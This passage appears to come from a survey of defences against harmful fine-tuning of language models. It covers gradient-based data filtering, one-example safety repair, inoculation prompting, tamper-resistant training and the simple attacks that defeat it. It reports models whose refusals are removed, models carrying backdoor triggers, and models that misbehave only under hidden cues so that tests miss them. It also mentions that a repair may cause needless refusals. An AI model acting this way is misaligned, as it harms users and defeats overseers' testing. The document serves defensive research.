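Screening examples one by one can miss harm that comes from the dataset as a whole. Stanford HAI (2024) describes training data that removed refusals even though moderation tools did not flag it. A better filter would check each example's effect on the model as well as its content.

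Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *GradShield*. Their safety score measures how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusing word than with a complying one. Like the method Reddy's group used to trace harm, the filter takes the product of two gradients, here those of the safety score and of the model's error on a training example. A large positive product means training on the example would make the model less likely to refuse. Calculating the products takes about as much computation as one pass of fine-tuning. One harmful request was enough to give a reliable score, so the provider doesn't need to repeat the calculation for hundreds.

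The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests it. If the model passes, the customer receives it without any data being filtered out. If it fails, the provider filters out the examples with the highest products, trains again from the original model and repeats the test. The provider adjusts the cut-off until the model is safe and useful, or rejects the job. In experiments with several kinds of harmful data, this procedure kept the attack success rate below 6 per cent.

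The procedure depends on its safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume is accurate. They exclude backdoors and attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher. A model with a secret trigger could pass the test at the first step, before the filter had examined anything. The score also measures only the tendency to refuse, so there is little reason to expect it to detect data that cause emergent misalignment, which can leave refusals almost intact.

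### Added safety data and limits on drift

A provider can also change the training itself. The simplest method is to mix examples of refusal with the customer's data, so that the model keeps practising what it might otherwise lose. Another is to penalise the model for moving away from its original weights. In its basic form, training then minimises:

error on the customer's data + λ · ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w stands for the current weights, w₀ for the original weights, and ‖w − w₀‖² for the sum of the squared differences between them. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the model stays safe because it can't learn anything.

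The distance a model's weights move is a crude measure of harm, because a few small updates can remove refusals while a much larger change may do no damage. Some methods therefore restrict particular changes rather than the total distance. One limits how far the model's predictions can shift for the first few tokens of an answer, where standard safety training has most of its effect.

*Safety at One Shot* compares several of these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on SQL database queries. Although the data were harmless, training on them raised the attack success rate from zero to 15.4 per cent. The table gives the attack success rate, the score for writing SQL and the extra GPU time.

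| Defence | Attack success | SQL score | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Making internal representations harder to shift, before fine-tuning (Vaccine) | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Alternating with safety data and limiting drift (Lisa) | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Removing harmful weights afterwards (Antidote) | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| Adding safety data tied to a secret trigger (BackdoorAlign) | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
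| Limiting changes to the first tokens (ConstrainedSFT) | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| Resetting some weights afterwards (DirectionAlign) | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| Adjusting the training token by token (STAR-DSS) | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Training on one safety example afterwards | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Protecting the first tokens worked much better than mixing in safety data or limiting drift in general, which agrees with the evidence that safety training is shallow. But its developers ran the comparison themselves, on one model from 2023, and the ranking could change with stronger attacks or different settings.

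A single success rate can also hide differences between defences. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combined Vaccine with Booster, which makes a model less sensitive to harmful updates. After an attack, the combination produced the least harmful content, while a version using only Booster refused most often, on half the requests. The test used ten prompts and one run per setting, so it supports measuring content and refusals separately but few broader conclusions.

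### Repair with one safety example

The last row of the table is the most surprising. In *Safety at One Shot*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, the researchers wrote refusals to 256 harmful requests and searched for the one that best restored a damaged model's original behaviour without harming its new skill. They chose a brief refusal to help someone get past security checks, then trained each damaged model on it ten times. The next table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for models damaged with 100 harmful examples.

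| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair returned each model to roughly its original level of safety or a little above it. Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six, so "full recovery" did not make it safe. Models that had learned to write SQL, summarise conversations or solve mathematics problems kept almost all of their new skill. Repairing GPT-4.1 took ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, and cut the success rate of harmful requests from 12.4 per cent to zero.

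The choice of safety example mattered, though a long search for a good one may be unnecessary. In a damaged Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2 per cent, three general refusals each lowered the rate to 0.3 per cent or less, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4 per cent. Adding more safety examples helped little further and began to reduce the model's performance on its ordinary task.

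Training on one refusal can substitute fairly well for training on many because refusals on different subjects call for similar changes to the weights. The researchers split the gradient of a safety example into independent directions. Twenty of these held 86 to 95 per cent of its energy (the sum of the squared sizes), although a weight matrix in such a model has thousands. The main directions for a general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set of 256 examples, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

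The repair also worked on backdoors. The attack success rate on Llama with the secret trigger fell from 92.7 per cent to zero, although the safety example did not contain the trigger. This is encouraging for providers, who could add the step to every fine-tuning job and lengthen each one by only a minute or two.

The tests of usefulness covered the new skill, general knowledge and conversation, but none of them is designed to detect needless refusals. A model trained ten times on a refusal might well refuse harmless questions about security. The repair also works only if whoever controls the model chooses to apply it. An attacker with the weights won't, and if the developer releases a repaired model, the attacker can damage it again.

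### Reversing emergent misalignment

Harmless data can also reverse emergent misalignment, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 updates, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of training examples as about 120 in one place and 200 in another. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of updates.

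Of the two repaired models, the one trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code, so its repair had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading without correcting the insecure coding itself. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 updates. Wang's group say that their result applies to this type of emergent misalignment and doesn't show that light fine-tuning can cure every type.

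Like early stopping, such a repair is only as reliable as the test used to check it, so some models that appear repaired may be misaligned in ways the usual questions don't detect.

### Misconduct that returns with the right cue

Dubiński's group tested this possibility in models that seemed sound after one of three common treatments: mixing good data with the bad, retraining on good data afterwards, or inoculation prompting. They call the result conditional misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some feature of the bad training data.

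For the first treatment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight open questions from the original insecure-code study, with and without an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Usual questions, at most 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure | Code format, 90% insecure |
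|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Even a model trained on data that was 90 per cent insecure code looked almost normal on the usual questions. In the code format, 20 per cent insecure code was enough to make more than 20 per cent of answers misaligned, although GPT-4o gave no such answers before fine-tuning. Some effect remained when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure. The misbehaviour went beyond bad code and was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

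The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject instead of a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and its truthfulness was unchanged. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

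The good examples may have taught the model when to misbehave, much as clean lists of numbers helped another model learn to reply in German only to Michael. A developer who dilutes bad data could get a model that behaves better in most conversations but is harder to test.

Retraining afterwards worked much better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time on the usual questions and 0.41 per cent of the time in the code format. A small problem remains, about one answer in 250 under conditions chosen to provoke it. So the study weakens the case for diluting bad data far more than the case for retraining. It does not directly test Wang's shorter repair with 120 to 200 examples, which may leave more misalignment behind.

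### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour seems expected. For example, if a model is trained to write insecure code under an instruction to act as a malicious assistant, it can produce the code by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change its usual character. The developer leaves the instruction out when using the model.

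Dubiński's group tried this with the 90 facts that give GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a prompt used the format of those examples. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back, the rate was close to 100 per cent, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed.

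A developer could avoid that instruction, but more worryingly, other instructions had a similar effect, including a harmless one to be funny and one with the opposite meaning. How often this happened varied greatly between training runs, from zero to 90 per cent for the instruction to be funny. A different inoculating instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only after prompts very similar to it. The outcome therefore depends on wording in a way that nobody can yet predict.

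This also changes the interpretation of an earlier control experiment, which trained models on insecure code that users had requested for a class. The results seemed to show that a good reason prevents emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with questions worded like the training requests, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. A good reason reduces the effect, but in some models it also becomes part of the cue that triggers misaligned answers.

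Two changes to the training data made inoculation safer. Training GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself, instead of another model's, reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent and eliminated it under the related instructions tested. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer reduced misalignment from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The reasoning may help because it makes explicit that the user wants a wrong answer.

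These differences matter because Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude, as Dubiński's group report. Anthropic found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. The small fine-tuning experiments don't contradict that figure, because they used a different kind of training, but they are still a reason to test the finished model under instructions that resemble those used for inoculation.

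A provider of hosted fine-tuning has an advantage because it holds the customer's data. It could put its safety questions in the same format as the training examples, or ask about the same subject, and compare the results with those for ordinary questions. A developer who doesn't know which examples were bad would have far more cues to try. Narrow tests can miss a lot of misalignment. According to Dubiński's group, Anthropic found that after safety training, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

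### Open weights

Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model safe even when someone can change its weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain two leading methods, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

TAR rehearses the attack. At each step, the developer simulates several updates of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Writing A(w) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training minimises:

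average harm of A(w) + λ · (loss of ordinary ability)

The average covers a range of simulated attacks. If the defence works, an attacker can't easily bring the harmful behaviour back with further training. However, the developer can simulate only a limited selection of attacks, and a real attacker may train for longer or in another way.

SEAM is designed to make the attack destroy the model. It trains the model so that the error gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposite directions. Every step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else, so in theory the attacker cannot get a model that is both compliant and capable.

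In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning defeated both methods, though they defeated TAR less often. They attribute the weakness to the assumption that an attacker needs to teach the model something harmful. Usually the model already learned it in pretraining, and the safeguards don't remove that knowledge. Adding a simulated version of one such attack to the training reduced the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20 per cent, which helps but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

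Both safeguards also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions. In TamperBench, the model protected by TAR had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could limit what the model knows by leaving the most dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A model that never learned how to make a particular weapon can't reveal the method, even if training on one mild request has removed its refusals. A similar lack of knowledge may explain why retraining the safer version of Stable Diffusion had so little effect on its violent images.

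This makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs enough accurate material to teach the model the subject, not just a few examples to change its behaviour. An attacker who has that material can still train the model on it, or put it in the prompt and ask for help using it. A search tool can also supply it. The protection is therefore strongest for knowledge that is hard to find and weak for anything a model can look up.

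The filter also has to remove dangerous facts without removing the science around them. Much of the knowledge a model would need to help with a biological weapon is also useful in medicine, and a model can sometimes infer a missing step from what remains. Developers also can't apply the method to weights that people have already downloaded.

Models need no rare knowledge for most of the behaviour in the single-example experiments, such as insulting a user, writing false news, flattering someone into a bad decision or recommending a reckless investment. A model has to understand cruelty and deceit to recognise them in a novel or warn a user about a fraud, so a developer can't remove that understanding without making the model less useful. Filtering can limit the damage when refusals fail, but it can't prevent a few examples from changing how the model behaves.
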